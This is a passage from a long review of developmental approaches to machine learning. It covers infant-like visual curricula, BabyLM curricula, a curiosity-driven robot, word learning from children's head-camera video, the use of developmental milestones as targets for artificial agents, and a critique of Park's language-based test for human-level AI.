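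Other teams have imitated babies' immature vision instead of their surroundings. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on object videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, with frames in their natural order. The schedule in *Supplementary Material for Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) has eight stages over 30 passes through the data. The first ten passes use a blur of 4 pixels and 20 to 36% of normal colour. The blur disappears for the last five passes, and colour reaches its full range in the last two. A version of this training did better than standard training at recognising objects and judging depth, including on kinds of images the networks had not trained on.

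*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* reports a similar experiment that varied sharpness, colour and sensitivity to contrast on a schedule based on decades of measurements of human eyesight. Image-recognition networks usually rely heavily on texture, so they might classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Networks trained on this schedule relied more on shape than any earlier ones, and handled distorted images better.

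These results are the best evidence that copying a feature of infancy improves a machine. They support a specific mechanism, in which poor early eyesight makes a network use shape, and they show a change in how the trained networks behave, not just in how fast they learn. But the experiments tested passive image recognition. They don't show that an agent with a body learns to reach or crawl better if its eyesight starts out blurred, and the blur might make it harder for the agent to find its hands.

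### Curricula in the BabyLM contest

In the 2025 BabyLM contest, teams trained language models on no more words than a child might hear. The most common approach, as in the year before, was to put the text in an order meant to help the model learn. However, Charpentier and colleagues found that the best results came from changing the model's design or what it learned to predict.

Order should have had a good chance of mattering in the contest, because organisers limited each model to the equivalent of ten passes over its text, and Sheybani and colleagues found that order matters most when training is short. But the contest was not a controlled experiment, since the teams differed in skill and computing power, and a popular method attracts weak entries as well as strong ones.

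The line between curricula and other methods is also less clear than the summary suggests. The organisers' model, GPT-BERT, which no entrant beat in the 100-million-word track, trained on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of its training, then 256 tokens, then 512 for the last 20%. Moving from short passages to longer ones is a curriculum, although the organisers treat the model as a baseline.

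In the track limited to 10 million words, the model with the highest score on language tasks was trained with something close to curiosity. It learned by filling in missing words, and the training program hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict, which resembles a reward for prediction error. The model scored 58.3 on the language tasks, compared with 57.3 for the best baseline, but only 8.4 on the tests of whether it behaves like a human reader or learner, where another entrant scored 31.5.

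Ordering text seems worth trying, but it is probably not the main reason children need so few words. It is also quite different from a baby's experience, in which parents, body and interests change together.

### A curious robot that learns commands

In the most thorough recent test of a curiosity reward combined with language, Tinker and colleagues trained a simulated robot to obey commands such as "push left the red pillar." When the study came out in *Science Advances* in July 2026, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, published by OIST, the Okinawa institute where the team works, presented it as evidence that play is much more efficient than rote instruction. The study's comparison was slightly different, because both groups of robots explored freely, earned a reward for carrying out commands, and received a bonus for varied movements. Only one group also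 received a reward for curiosity.

That reward measures how much an observation changes the robot's beliefs. Let *p* be the robot's beliefs about its situation before it looks and *q* its beliefs afterwards. The reward is the difference between the two, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*).

Suppose the only question is whether a block will tip over when the robot pushes it. If the robot thinks the chances are even and then sees the block fall, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it was already 90% sure the block would fall, the reward is about 0.11. Tinker gives the example of biting into a dark square that looks like chocolate and finding it is liquorice.

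The predicting part of the program learns to make this difference as small as possible, while the part that chooses actions learns to make it large. The robot therefore keeps looking for situations that its predictions do not yet cover. However, this reward can have the same problem as prediction error. Each toss of a fair coin also takes the robot from even chances to certainty, so the robot would receive a reward of 0.69 every time. The robot's simulated world contained two objects and nothing like a tossed coin, so the experiment did not show how the method handles noise.

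The curiosity reward roughly halved the training the robots needed. Robots that were curious about sight, touch and the position of the arm did better than robots with no curiosity, and robots that were also curious about the tutor's voice did best. The differences were largest for complicated actions such as pushing, according to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), because the robot has to find the right object, go to it and push it the right way.

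Halfway through training, the curious robots often knocked things over without being asked to, which OIST describes as play. The behaviour is not surprising, because the robots were rewarded for causing unexpected events, but it was not written into the reward the way Baby Sophia's milestones were.

Variety in the commands mattered as much as curiosity. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed 48 commands, success on new commands fell to 29%. But the robots in this test trained on 16 commands, compared with 60 in the main experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rich vocabulary from that of more examples.

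Nobody set the order in which the robots learned, and Tinker and colleagues expected them to master simple actions before complicated ones. Pushing left and right did develop late, but the robots learned to watch an object, approach it, push it forward and touch its top at about the same rate. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of the ten robots got these right early on, then got worse as they picked up the general pattern, and later recovered. Children similarly say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

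The match with children is interesting for the scientific claim, but it is not evidence for curiosity, because earlier neural networks that learned the English past tense showed the same pattern without a curiosity reward. Average success on the swapped commands was only 51%, and individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%.

Jun Tani, who leads the unit, said the robots "are not thinking like children". These robots trained from scratch for about 60,000 rounds, with every word and object available from the beginning. Tinker and colleagues expect that the robots would learn faster if they were given basic skills in seeing and moving first, and simple commands before complicated ones.

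## Training on recordings of infancy instead of interaction

Raising an agent requires a body, a world and a caregiver. It is much cheaper to record what a real baby sees and hears and train a program on the recording. The program receives a baby's input, but it cannot act and nobody responds to it, so its position is much like that of the passive kitten in the carousel. These experiments therefore also help to estimate how much a learner can get from an infant's experience without taking part in it.

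The recordings are *egocentric video*, filmed from the learner's point of view, usually by a camera on the baby's head. Sheybani and colleagues used such video to test whether the order of experience affects learning. Most other teams have used it to test whether a program can learn what words refer to.

### Two collections of home video

For *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), three families recorded about two hours a week, starting when their babies were 6 to 8 months old and stopping at 24 to 31 months. The babies wore a small wide-angle camera on a headband. Published totals range from 415 to over 500 hours. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports 478 hours and kept only 138 after removing very short clips, doubtful transcripts and speech that did not match the picture.

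*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) is larger and sharper. Its first release has 868 hours of video from 31 families with children aged about 6 months to 3 years. The camera sits on a safety helmet and has a tall field of view, so it can capture an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands at the same time. By 2026 the collection had grown to 2,701 hours from 51 children.

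These recordings still cover only a small part of a childhood. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, assume that a young child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year. Recording for two hours a week therefore captures about 2.6% of a child's waking life. BabyView's first release averages 28 hours per child, or 0.3% of the waking hours between 6 months and 3 years. All 868 hours equal about eleven weeks of one toddler's waking time.

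The recordings also leave out touch, taste, smell, the sense of limb position and the commands the baby's brain sends to its muscles. BabyView's camera has motion sensors, but their readings do not show whether the child turned her head or her father turned while carrying her. A head camera also does not show exactly where the eyes are pointing. Most of the programs read transcripts, which lose the tone of voice, and automatic transcription of BabyView made about 35 errors for every 100 words. The families are also unusual. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists, and 24 of the 31 BabyView families had a parent with a graduate degree.

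Privacy accounts for some of the gaps. These cameras film faces, homes and arguments, and a baby cannot consent. Sullivan and colleagues left out videos when they could not get agreement from everyone identifiable. Long and colleagues gave families six months to withdraw any part of a recording, and their collection leaves out bath time. Both teams share their videos through Databrary, an archive that admits only researchers whose institutions have signed an agreement, and forbids them to identify the families or pass the videos on. Frank and colleagues require the same authorisation to download the vision networks they trained on BabyView.

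These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it. The published description of SAYCam gives the families' home areas, the mothers' profession and one child's medical diagnosis, so an acquaintance could probably recognise the families. The rules also make it harder for outsiders to check scientific claims against the footage.

### One child's words

The model mentioned earlier that picked the right picture about 62% of the time was trained on recordings from SAYCam. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one boy, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

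Their program has two parts. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, **v**, and the other does the same for an utterance, **u**. The vision part first learned from the boy's video alone, without labels. Training then adjusted the two parts so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment got similar lists, while frames and words from different moments got dissimilar ones. For frame *i* in a batch, the quantity to reduce is

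−log [ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ/*τ*) ],

where **v**·**u** measures similarity and *τ* sets how sharply the program distinguishes between close matches. Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.5 to its own utterance and 0.3 and 0.2 to two others. With *τ* = 0.07, the three exponentials are about 1,265, 73 and 17, so the program gives the right utterance a 93% share and has little left to correct. If all three similarities were equal, the share would be a third and the correction much larger. A second, matching term starts from the utterance and looks for the frame.

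This is a version of *cross-situational learning*, the theory that children learn a word by noticing what tends to be present when they hear it. Vong and colleagues tested the program by having it choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing would score 25%. One set of pictures came from the boy's own videos and covered 22 concepts, and the other had photographs of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds.

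| Training | Boy's own videos | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the speech that went with them | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Frames paired with random utterances | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Vision part left untrained | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, which trained on 400 million web images with text | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The second row shows that the program learned from the pairing of words and scenes, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when the pairing was random. On the boy's own videos, it came close to CLIP, a model trained on far more data. On new photographs, it scored above 50% for only 16 of the 64 concepts. It also mistakenly connected the word "hand" with sand, because the adults mostly used the word when the boy was playing with sand.

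Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, checked whether the original result depended on using test pictures from the training videos or on the particular child. A program trained on different videos of the same boy did just as well (57.1%, compared with 56.9%). Programs trained separately on each of the three children's videos scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 concepts, again with four pictures, so the first result was not limited to one child.

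Repetition is a more serious problem, because the original program went through its shuffled data up to 400 times, while a child lives each day once and in order. Bowers (2025) argued that this rules out any conclusion about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, therefore showed a program the boy's video once, in order. It scored 27.5%, barely above chance. A program that also stored past experience and kept practising on it reached 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for the original method. This second program could store up to 60% of the video, and its score fell to about 38% when it could store only 12%. A program can therefore learn in real time, but how well it learns depends heavily on how much it can store and replay.

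### More hours of video

Adding to the 61 hours of recordings improved word learning only a little. When Vong and Lake gave their program about 3.5 times as much of the boy's data, its score rose from 56.9% to 63.2%.

Long and colleagues found a similar pattern for vision on its own. They trained networks on unlabeled frames from BabyView and SAYCam, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test. The networks improved as the data grew, but the best score was about 53%. The same method reached 78% after training on ImageNet's own photographs, which people had selected, and 85% after training on a larger curated collection. Adding the second half of BabyView raised one measure by a point and left another unchanged.

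Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the method would need more than 10 million hours of such video to match people. At 4,000 waking hours a year, that is 2,500 years of childhood. The exact figure means little, because the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and ImageNet includes many categories that no toddler could name. But it still shows that a child cannot be learning to see in this way from video alone. A network trained on first-person video by adults scored only 54%, so children's video is not especially bad for training.

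A small language model trained on 1.7 million words from BabyView transcripts scored 63.5% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%. Training on the same amount of hand-transcribed speech gave 63.7%, and training on 24.5 million words of it gave 78.3%. The words from a baby's home are useful training data, so the difficulty lies in the pictures and in connecting them to the words.

### Speech that does not match the scene

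Parents often talk about things their child cannot see. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to score how well each utterance in part of BabyView matched the picture, after checking that CLIP's scores agreed reasonably well with human judgments. About 12.6% of what adults said was a good match. "There's your green chair" scored well, but a remark about the cows the family would see in Ohio did not. The rate was about twice as high in some families as in others.

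Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, tested how much this *semantic alignment* matters. They compared similarity scores for real pairs of pictures and speech with scores for the same material shuffled. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of scores have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if every score were either high or low, and 90% of real pairs and 10% of shuffled pairs scored high, the measure would be 0.53. With 56% and 44%, it would be about 0.01, which is the value for BabyView.

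They then trained the same kind of model on four collections of similar size and tested it on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using words from its own training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Alignment | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with written captions | 0.916 | 66.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% |
| First-person video by adults | 0.017 | 50.8% |
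| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% |

Better-aligned data gave better results, except that the results for the two weakest collections were too close to rank. But the collections also differ in many other ways, including picture quality, so Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched some of the captions in the collection of captioned photographs. The score fell from 66.5% to 65.9% with a quarter of the captions mismatched, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all.

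This is good evidence that alignment affects learning, because nothing else changed. The models also tolerated a lot of mismatch, keeping most of the benefit when only a quarter of the captions matched. BabyView probably has fewer good matches than that, which would put it between 75% and 100% mismatched, where the benefit drops steeply and the experiment had no data. It is therefore hard to say how much of BabyView's poor result comes from the speech and how much from the pictures.

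Frank and colleagues separated these two causes using the 2026 release of BabyView. They kept the vision network fixed and trained only the connection between pictures and words. With a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the program scored 81.6% on new photographs of 60 common objects, where guessing gives 25%. With vision networks trained on BabyView, it scored far lower, though still above chance with enough data. The internet-trained network also did better on frames from BabyView itself, so its advantage did not come simply from having seen similar photographs.

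They also asked Google's Gemini model to judge whether each utterance referred to something visible. It picked out about 10% of the pairs, although human checks suggested the true figure was closer to 16%. A program trained on this tenth alone scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Removing the same pairs from the full collection lowered the score sharply. This program therefore learned object names mostly from a small number of clear moments.

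The 81.6% is compatible with Lin and colleagues' 53.6%. Lin and colleagues' models could not use any outside data, while Frank's program relied on vision learned from internet data. Lin and colleagues' test also included rare words and grammar. Anyone judging a claim that a model "learned from a baby's experience" should ask what else it learned from, including any model that chose its training examples.

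### Getting more from the same recordings

Some researchers have changed the learning method rather than the recordings. Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026) estimate in *GAVAGAI* that 74% of the meaningful words in one SAYCam child's recordings name nothing in view. A program that has to attach every word to some part of the picture will attach many words to whatever is always there, such as the floor. In their test with four pictures, forcing the program to do this lowered the score from 32.4% to 28.1%. Allowing a word to refer to nothing raised it to 41.5%, and also limiting how many words could attach to one object raised it to 48.7%. Their vision network had already trained on other images, so this result, too, does not come from infant experience alone.

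In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) changed Vong's program to follow objects from frame to frame and match speech to those objects instead of to the whole picture. Its average score on 15 concepts rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. They report only one run of each program, so a gain this small could be luck.

### What recordings can show about interaction

Vong's program learned some word meanings without acting. This counts against the strongest version of the argument for interaction, that a learner must control its own experience to connect words with things. But the boy wearing the camera turned towards things and picked them up, and adults talked to him about them. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their program benefited from his actions and attention. It might have learned much less from a camera fixed to a living-room wall.

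Some evidence suggests that children can learn words without being spoken to directly. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) studied babies in a Tseltal Maya community in Mexico, where adults seldom talk to infants. The babies knew common nouns and greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing. However, they could still move, look around and handle things, so they were passive only as listeners.

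The poor results on BabyView are not evidence that action was the missing part, because a passive model can fail for many reasons. Lin and colleagues reasonably suggest that future models may need to connect language with actions and use social cues such as gaze and pointing, but they also list better attention, longer memory and more tolerance of mismatched speech. Frank's program did far better with different eyesight and a cleaner selection of speech, and Pal's did far better with a different learning rule, though none of these changes involved action.

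Acting could still be how a child gets good data, as when a baby picks up a cup and her father names it. If that is the main benefit of interaction, an engineer could get much of it by filtering recordings, as Frank and colleagues did. But filtering will not be enough if acting also teaches something that no selection of video contains.

Recordings of real babies cannot settle whether interaction matters for learning, because nobody can put the program in the baby's place and let it choose differently. A software version of the kitten carousel could, if one agent explored while a caregiver responded to it, and a second agent passively received everything the first one sensed. A third agent could receive only the sight and sound from the explorer's record, to show how much of any difference comes from the senses that a head camera misses.

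## Choosing developmental milestones as targets

An agent's builders have to decide what it should be able to do and by when, whether it learns by acting or from recordings. Developmental researchers usually borrow these targets from the milestones children reach. The age given for a milestone depends on how the behaviour was defined, which children were observed, and what share of them had to show it.

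### How a behaviour becomes a milestone

A milestone has to be worded so that two observers can agree on whether it has been met. In 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised the checklists it gives to parents and doctors. *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, by Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues, describes how eight specialists did this, in part by removing vague words such as "begins". For example, the six-month item "Begins to pass things from one hand to another" became "Moves things from one hand to her other hand" and moved to the nine-month checklist.

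Researchers then need a reference sample. They observe children of many ages, or ask their parents, and work out what share show the behaviour at each age. *Coupling and Differentiation in Early Development* (Kinedu, 2026) gives curves of this share by age for 407 milestones, based on answers from parents who use Kinedu's child development app. The share of children who take a couple of steps rises from 6% at about six months to 95% at two years.

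The last choice is what share of children must show a milestone by the age assigned to it. Zubler and colleagues give the example of a milestone that 50% of children reach by 11 months and 90% by 16 months. If the share rises steadily in between, it passes 75% at about 14 months. The CDC now expects at least 75% of children to show a milestone by the age on the list, so this one went on the 15-month list. A 50% rule would have put it on the 12-month list, and a 90% rule on the 18-month list.

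The CDC's older lists, like most others, placed each milestone at roughly the average age children reach it. The specialists rejected this because half of children have not reached a milestone by the median age, which encourages parents and doctors to wait and see. They also rejected the ages by which 85% or 90% of children reach a milestone, because too many children at risk would miss an early check. The 75% rule is therefore a compromise that suits doctors, and it doesn't mark a change in a baby's development. Some critics disliked the result, and Disability Scoop's *Changes To CDC's Developmental Milestone Checklists Met With Skepticism* (2022) notes that not having started to talk used to cause concern at 12 months and now does so at 15.

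Other countries use different thresholds. *Standardization of a Developmental Milestone Scale Using Data From Children in Israel* sets each milestone at the age by which 95% of children succeed. For 18 of its 59 milestones, more than 95% already succeeded at the earliest check, so the true age could be lower. A statement that an agent has "reached a 12-month milestone" is hard to interpret without the threshold.

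### The main instruments

The Bayley Scales are the test professionals use most often to assess infants' development. According to StatPearls' *Bayley Scales Of Infant and Toddler Development*, the fourth edition, Bayley-4, covers ages 16 days to 42 months and takes 30 to 70 minutes. A trained examiner scores each item 2 if the child has mastered the skill, 1 if it is emerging and 0 if it is absent. The test is *norm-referenced*, meaning it compares a child with others of the same age, whereas a *criterion-referenced* test compares the child with a fixed list of skills. The norms come from 1,700 children in 17 age groups of 100, according to Pearson's *By the Numbers* (2019), so the lowest-scoring tenth of each age group is ten children.

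The Mullen Scales of Early Learning (1995) are an older test of the same kind. The NIH Baby Toolbox, an iPad app that the US National Institutes of Health commissioned and released in February 2025, includes parts of them. Northwestern University's *A new tool to track infant development* (2025) presents the app as a new national standard. The toolbox divides development into cognition, movement, and social and emotional skills. *Development and validation of the NIH Baby Toolbox® language measures* lists two Mullen scales among its six language tests, and *Development and validation of the NIH Baby Toolbox® Executive Function and Memory* (2025) describes an iPad version of a third Mullen scale, which tests visual skills. Some of the new tests record where a baby looks, and in others an older child touches the screen.

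The CDC checklists are much simpler. Parents can fill them in at home, and their purpose is to start a conversation with a doctor.

| Instrument | Ages | Content | Reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayley-4 (2019) | 16 days to 42 months | 81 cognitive, 79 language and 104 movement items, plus questionnaires | 1,700 children in the US |
| NIH Baby Toolbox (2025) | 1 to 42 months | More than 30 tests | 2,515 children in the US |
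| CDC checklists (2022) | 2 months to 5 years | 159 milestones on 12 lists | None of its own |

The toolbox figures come from NICHD's *NIH Baby Toolbox available for researchers as mobile app* and *NIH Baby Toolbox® methodology and norms development*. The reference sample includes 473 Spanish-speaking children, and the toolbox's developers weighted the sample to match the US Census.

Zubler and colleagues searched for earlier studies to inform the checklists and found 1,027 articles, of which 34 were useful. They had data on the ages at which children reach 127 of the 159 milestones and relied on other tests and expert opinion for the rest. The evidence is strongest for movement, where 68% of milestones had at least three sources of age data. More than half of the cognitive and social milestones had one or none. A team that picks its targets from the checklists will therefore find the least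 evidence for cognitive and social abilities, which are the hardest to define in a machine.

Experts also disagree about which milestones belong on a list. *The feasibility of a crowd-based early developmental milestone tracking application* cites a comparison of the older CDC list with three others, in which only 17.9% of the milestones overlapped.

### What milestones offer a machine builder

Milestones cover movement, perception, language, thinking and social life, so a list of them tests an agent's breadth, which a claim of generality requires. First-year milestones require little or no language. Milestones also come with data from children. Because psychologists wrote them for another purpose, a team cannot easily shape them to suit its agent.

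Developmental milestones also come in a rough order. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Bayley-4 Cognitive Scale in Greece* (2026) tested 500 children aged 16 days to 42 months to see whether those who pass a hard item also pass the easier ones. The coefficient was 0.92 after the researchers removed one item, and 1 would mean that they always do. Much of this order comes from age, since a three-year-old can do nearly everything a newborn can. The coefficient does not show that each skill depends on the one before it, which a builder would need to know to plan a curriculum.

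Milestones written for children usually need changes before a machine can attempt them, and the changes can leave the builder without human data for comparison. *BabyVLM-V2*, which trained a model on the SAYCam videos, based its ten tests on the NIH Baby Toolbox after consulting two psychologists. The original tests have only a couple of examples each and use cartoon pictures. *BabyVLM-V2* replaces these with thousands of examples from real video and replaces eye tracking with multiple-choice questions. The new tests leave out movement and social skills. They have been checked on adults but not yet given to children, so the toolbox's norms do not apply to them.

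Even unchanged, the Bayley-4 is not quite the same test for a machine as for an infant. According to the documentation of the HBCD Study, a large US study of early development, examiners may ask a parent about behaviour they have not seen, and they did so in 95% of the sessions that produced the norms. An agent has no parent to ask, and although its developers could answer instead, they are hardly neutral.

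### Turning SEDRo's stages into pass conditions

The developers of SEDRo, the virtual nursery, drew up the most explicit set of infant milestones for an artificial agent. Pothula and colleagues divide development into four stages. Here is a selection of the milestones:

| Stage | Seeing and attending | Moving | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus | None | Touches own face | None | None |
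| Immobile, under 3 months | Predicts a regular pattern, prefers faces | Grasps with an open hand | Distinguishes its mother tongue from a foreign language | Perceives itself in a mirror |
| Crawling, 4 to 10 months | Tracks hidden objects, detects where someone is looking | Distinguishes its own movements from another's | Babbles in syllables | Fears heights |
| Walking, 11 to 18 months | Points to show things to others | Partly combines vision and movement | Says single words | Uses a hook as a tool |

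Each test has to distinguish two stages of development, so an agent passes only if it behaves like the younger infants at first and like the older ones later. Three of the entries illustrate this.

**Predicting a pattern.** Two-month-olds do not anticipate the next picture in a regular sequence, but at three and a half months infants move their eyes to its location about 200 milliseconds before it appears. SEDRo runs at 100 steps a second, so the agent's eyes should move about 20 steps early. An agent that constantly swings its eyes from side to side would sometimes be early by luck, so the test also needs a random sequence. The agent passes if it is early more often with the regular sequence. It should show no such difference when it has the senses and experience of a two-month-old.

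Pothula and colleagues place fear of heights "after crawling" instead of giving an age. A fair test needs two copies of the agent with equally mature bodies, one that has crawled and one that a simulated adult has carried around for the same time. If crawling causes the fear, only the one that crawled should avoid a steep drop. If the designers penalise the agent for falling, avoiding the drop is a task they set rather than a result of the agent's development.

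According to the same list, babies can distinguish male from female faces at three months but have lost the ability by nine months. To match this pattern, an agent has to lose the ability too. This is a good test of whether the agent develops like an infant, because a program built only to be capable would be unlikely to show the loss. But it would be absurd for a team that wants general competence to count the loss as progress.

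The last stage on the list goes up to 18 months, but the nursery provides experience only up to 12, so an agent could fail a late milestone because it never had the chance to learn it. Most of the ages come from laboratory experiments that compare groups of babies, such as newborns with three-month-olds. These experiments show that a group's behaviour changes between two ages but not what share of babies change, so they can't show whether an agent is unusually late. Pothula and colleagues suggest that researchers might replay the relevant experiences to an agent that misses a milestone. That is sensible teaching, but the milestone then becomes part of the agent's training and is no longer a held-out task.

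### Normal children vary widely

Children reach the same milestone at very different ages. Kinedu estimates that for a typical physical milestone, the fastest 10% of children succeed by 3.9 months, half by 7.9 months and 90% by 14.2 months. For language, the range is 4.5 to 18 months. An agent that passes a physical milestone after eight months' worth of experience therefore matches some quick four-month-olds and some slow one-year-olds on that milestone.

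Part of that spread comes from how parents answer. In Kinedu's data, parents said yes to 15.3% of questions about skills that children normally show at least a year later. The company estimates that about 11% of a child's apparent standing reflects how generously the parent answers. Its users also chose to install the app, so they may not be typical families.

Variation also means that healthy children often miss milestones. A CDC checklist has about 13 items. If 75% of children passed each item, and the items were unrelated, only 2.4% would pass all 13 (0.75¹³). The true share is higher, because many items are easier and a child who passes one is more likely to pass others. Even so, an agent that misses two items may be doing as well as an ordinary child, and one that passes them all may be doing better.

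Some children skip a stage. Crawling is the best-known example, since some babies shuffle along on their bottoms or go straight to walking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the CDC had removed crawling from its milestone checklists. A team that requires its agent to crawl before it walks is requiring something many healthy babies never do. Fear of heights is a better target if the agent is expected to develop it after moving around by itself, rather than after crawling.

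### Norms belong to a population

The Bayley-4 norms come mostly from American children. Researchers elsewhere often adapt the test, and *Comparison of the Performance of Iranian Azeri-Speaking Children* scores children against both Iranian and reference norms. Some items depend on what a home contains. For example, one CDC milestone is using things the right way, "like a phone, cup, or book", which a child can show only if such objects are around. Zubler and colleagues used data from many countries but left open whether milestones differ between cultures.

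A simulated home can differ from an ordinary home even more than homes differ across cultures. If it has no stairs, an agent will miss the stair-climbing milestone however capable it is. The same applies to milestones that require fingers or hearing if the agent lacks them. Developers should remove milestones that the agent's body or world makes impossible and report the removals, because a score out of 40 possible items is not comparable to a score out of all 159.

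### Areas that develop together and then separate

In their first year, babies tend to advance in several areas at once. Stenhaug, Ram and Frank used data on 21,861 children from Kinedu's app to measure how closely a child's gains in one area, such as movement, went with the same child's gains in another, such as language. A correlation of 1 would mean the gains always went together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation fell from about 0.75 early in the first year to 0.15 later.

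Kinedu repeated the analysis on 3.5 million children. The correlation fell from 0.49 in the first months to 0.27 around the first birthday, and later settled at about a quarter below its first-year level. The decline is smaller than in the original study but has a similar shape. The two studies are not independent, since both used parents' answers in the same app, and Kinedu has a commercial interest in showing that its questions work. *The latent factor structure of developmental change in early childhood* (Stenhaug and Frank, 2020) found a similar pattern in earlier work on parents' reports, with two separate dimensions enough to describe the youngest children, compared with three for the whole range from birth to 55 months.

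When Kinedu compared children with each other, those ahead in one area were usually ahead in the rest, and this link grew slightly stronger with age. The areas appear separate only in comparisons that follow the same child over time.

A few milestones in one area give some idea of a young baby's progress in the others. The same can't be assumed of an artificial agent, because its vision and movement may be separate programs with nothing in common. A team therefore has to test every area it makes claims about.

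A team that wants to model infants could set this pattern as a target and measure whether its agent's areas of development advance together early on and less so later. It would have to rule out that the pattern comes only from how the agent was programmed. SEDRo's infant matures on a schedule, so its vision and movement could improve together simply because the programmers chose the same dates for both.

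### What a milestone predicts

Doctors care about milestones because a missed one may signal a wider problem. A baby who does not reach for things at the usual age may have weak muscles, poor sight, or a condition that will affect many other skills. In Kinedu's data, one early assessment had a correlation of 0.61 with a child's later standing, which accounts for 37% of the variation. It hardly predicted how fast the child would progress (a correlation of 0.12). The correlation with later standing was also much weaker for young babies over longer periods, at 0.23 over two years for those assessed at three to four months.

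Milestones predict later development in children because children share traits such as a growing brain and a body that matures as a whole, which a machine may lack. Baby Sophia touched most of its body because its designers rewarded that, which gives no reason to expect it to reach for a toy next. Passing a milestone is evidence of little beyond the ability the milestone tests, until someone shows that agents that pass it go on to learn other things faster.

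Even for children, Zubler and colleagues stress that the milestone checklists should not be used to diagnose anything or replace proper screening tests, and that nobody has checked whether they lead to earlier help. Using them to certify that a robot is developing normally goes well beyond their purpose.

### One test instead of a list

In *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Deokgun Park (2020), whose group built SEDRo, proposes a single test that could replace the whole list. Park argues that existing tests are either too hard or too narrow. The Turing test and the "robot college student" test, in which a machine has to earn a degree, require the agent to already have language. They also need human participants, which makes them expensive and hard to repeat. Games such as Go are practical tests, but nobody thinks that winning at Go amounts to human-level intelligence.

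Park thinks the distinctive human ability is learning from other people's experiences through language. Someone who has never seen cola, tries it and likes it becomes more likely to drink it. Hearing "Cola is a black, sparkling drink. I drank it, and it tasted good" should have the same effect. By contrast, a dolphin that learns from another dolphin that there is a shark over the reef gains only information about its surroundings, because it already avoided sharks.

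The definition builds on this example. Let π be the agent's *behaviour policy*, the rule that links what it senses to what it does. An agent has human-level intelligence if, for every experience *e* it could have, there is a description *d* such that

π after living through *e* = π after hearing *d*.

Park (2021), in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent's language as the set of pairs (*e*, *d*) of an experience and a description for which receiving the description changes the agent's behavior in the same way as having the experience. The test places an agent whose set is empty in a suitable environment with a caregiver who teaches it. The agent passes if it acquires even one pair. Researchers check by telling it something like "The red ball is delicious" or "The blue pyramid is hot" and seeing whether it treats the object differently.

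Park argues by induction that one pair is enough. If the agent can learn a first pair without any earlier language, it can add more in the same way until it has a description for every experience.

### Where the induction fails

A proof by induction must show that the agent can learn a first pair, and that an agent that has learned any number of pairs can learn one more. The test establishes only the first. Park assumes the second, although an agent could run out of memory or reach the limit of what its learning method can represent.

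Endless learning would not be enough, because an agent's language could grow forever and still cover only one kind of experience. The agent could learn that the red ball is hot, that the blue ball is hot, and so on for every object it meets, without ever learning a description that involves a promise, a joke or next Tuesday.

Dogs are the obvious counterexample. Some border collies have learned the names of hundreds of toys, but none has gone on to learn a human language. Park partly answers this by counting following verbal commands as learning through rewards, and a toy's name does not replace an experience in the way the sentence about cola does. But a dog might burn its nose on a stove while its owner shouts "hot!", and later stay away from a radiator because the owner says "hot!" beside it. The word has then replaced a second burn, which is arguably one pair, and if that counts, the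 dog passes.

The definition, by contrast, is too strict. People would fail it, because nobody learns to ride a bicycle as well from a description as from practice.

Failing the test is also hard to interpret because, as Park acknowledges, either the environment or the agent may be at fault. A list of milestones gives a team somewhere to start looking, for example if the agent never learned to follow its mother's gaze.

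### What language models have changed

Park proposed the test just after the language model GPT-3 appeared. He doubted that such systems had the ability he meant, because their words were not connected to senses, actions and rewards.

Today's leading models do much of what the cola example describes. If a user tells a model that a certain command will delete her files, the model can avoid that command for the rest of the task without having tried it. People are no longer the only ones who can learn from a description, though what a model learns this way may not last beyond the task.

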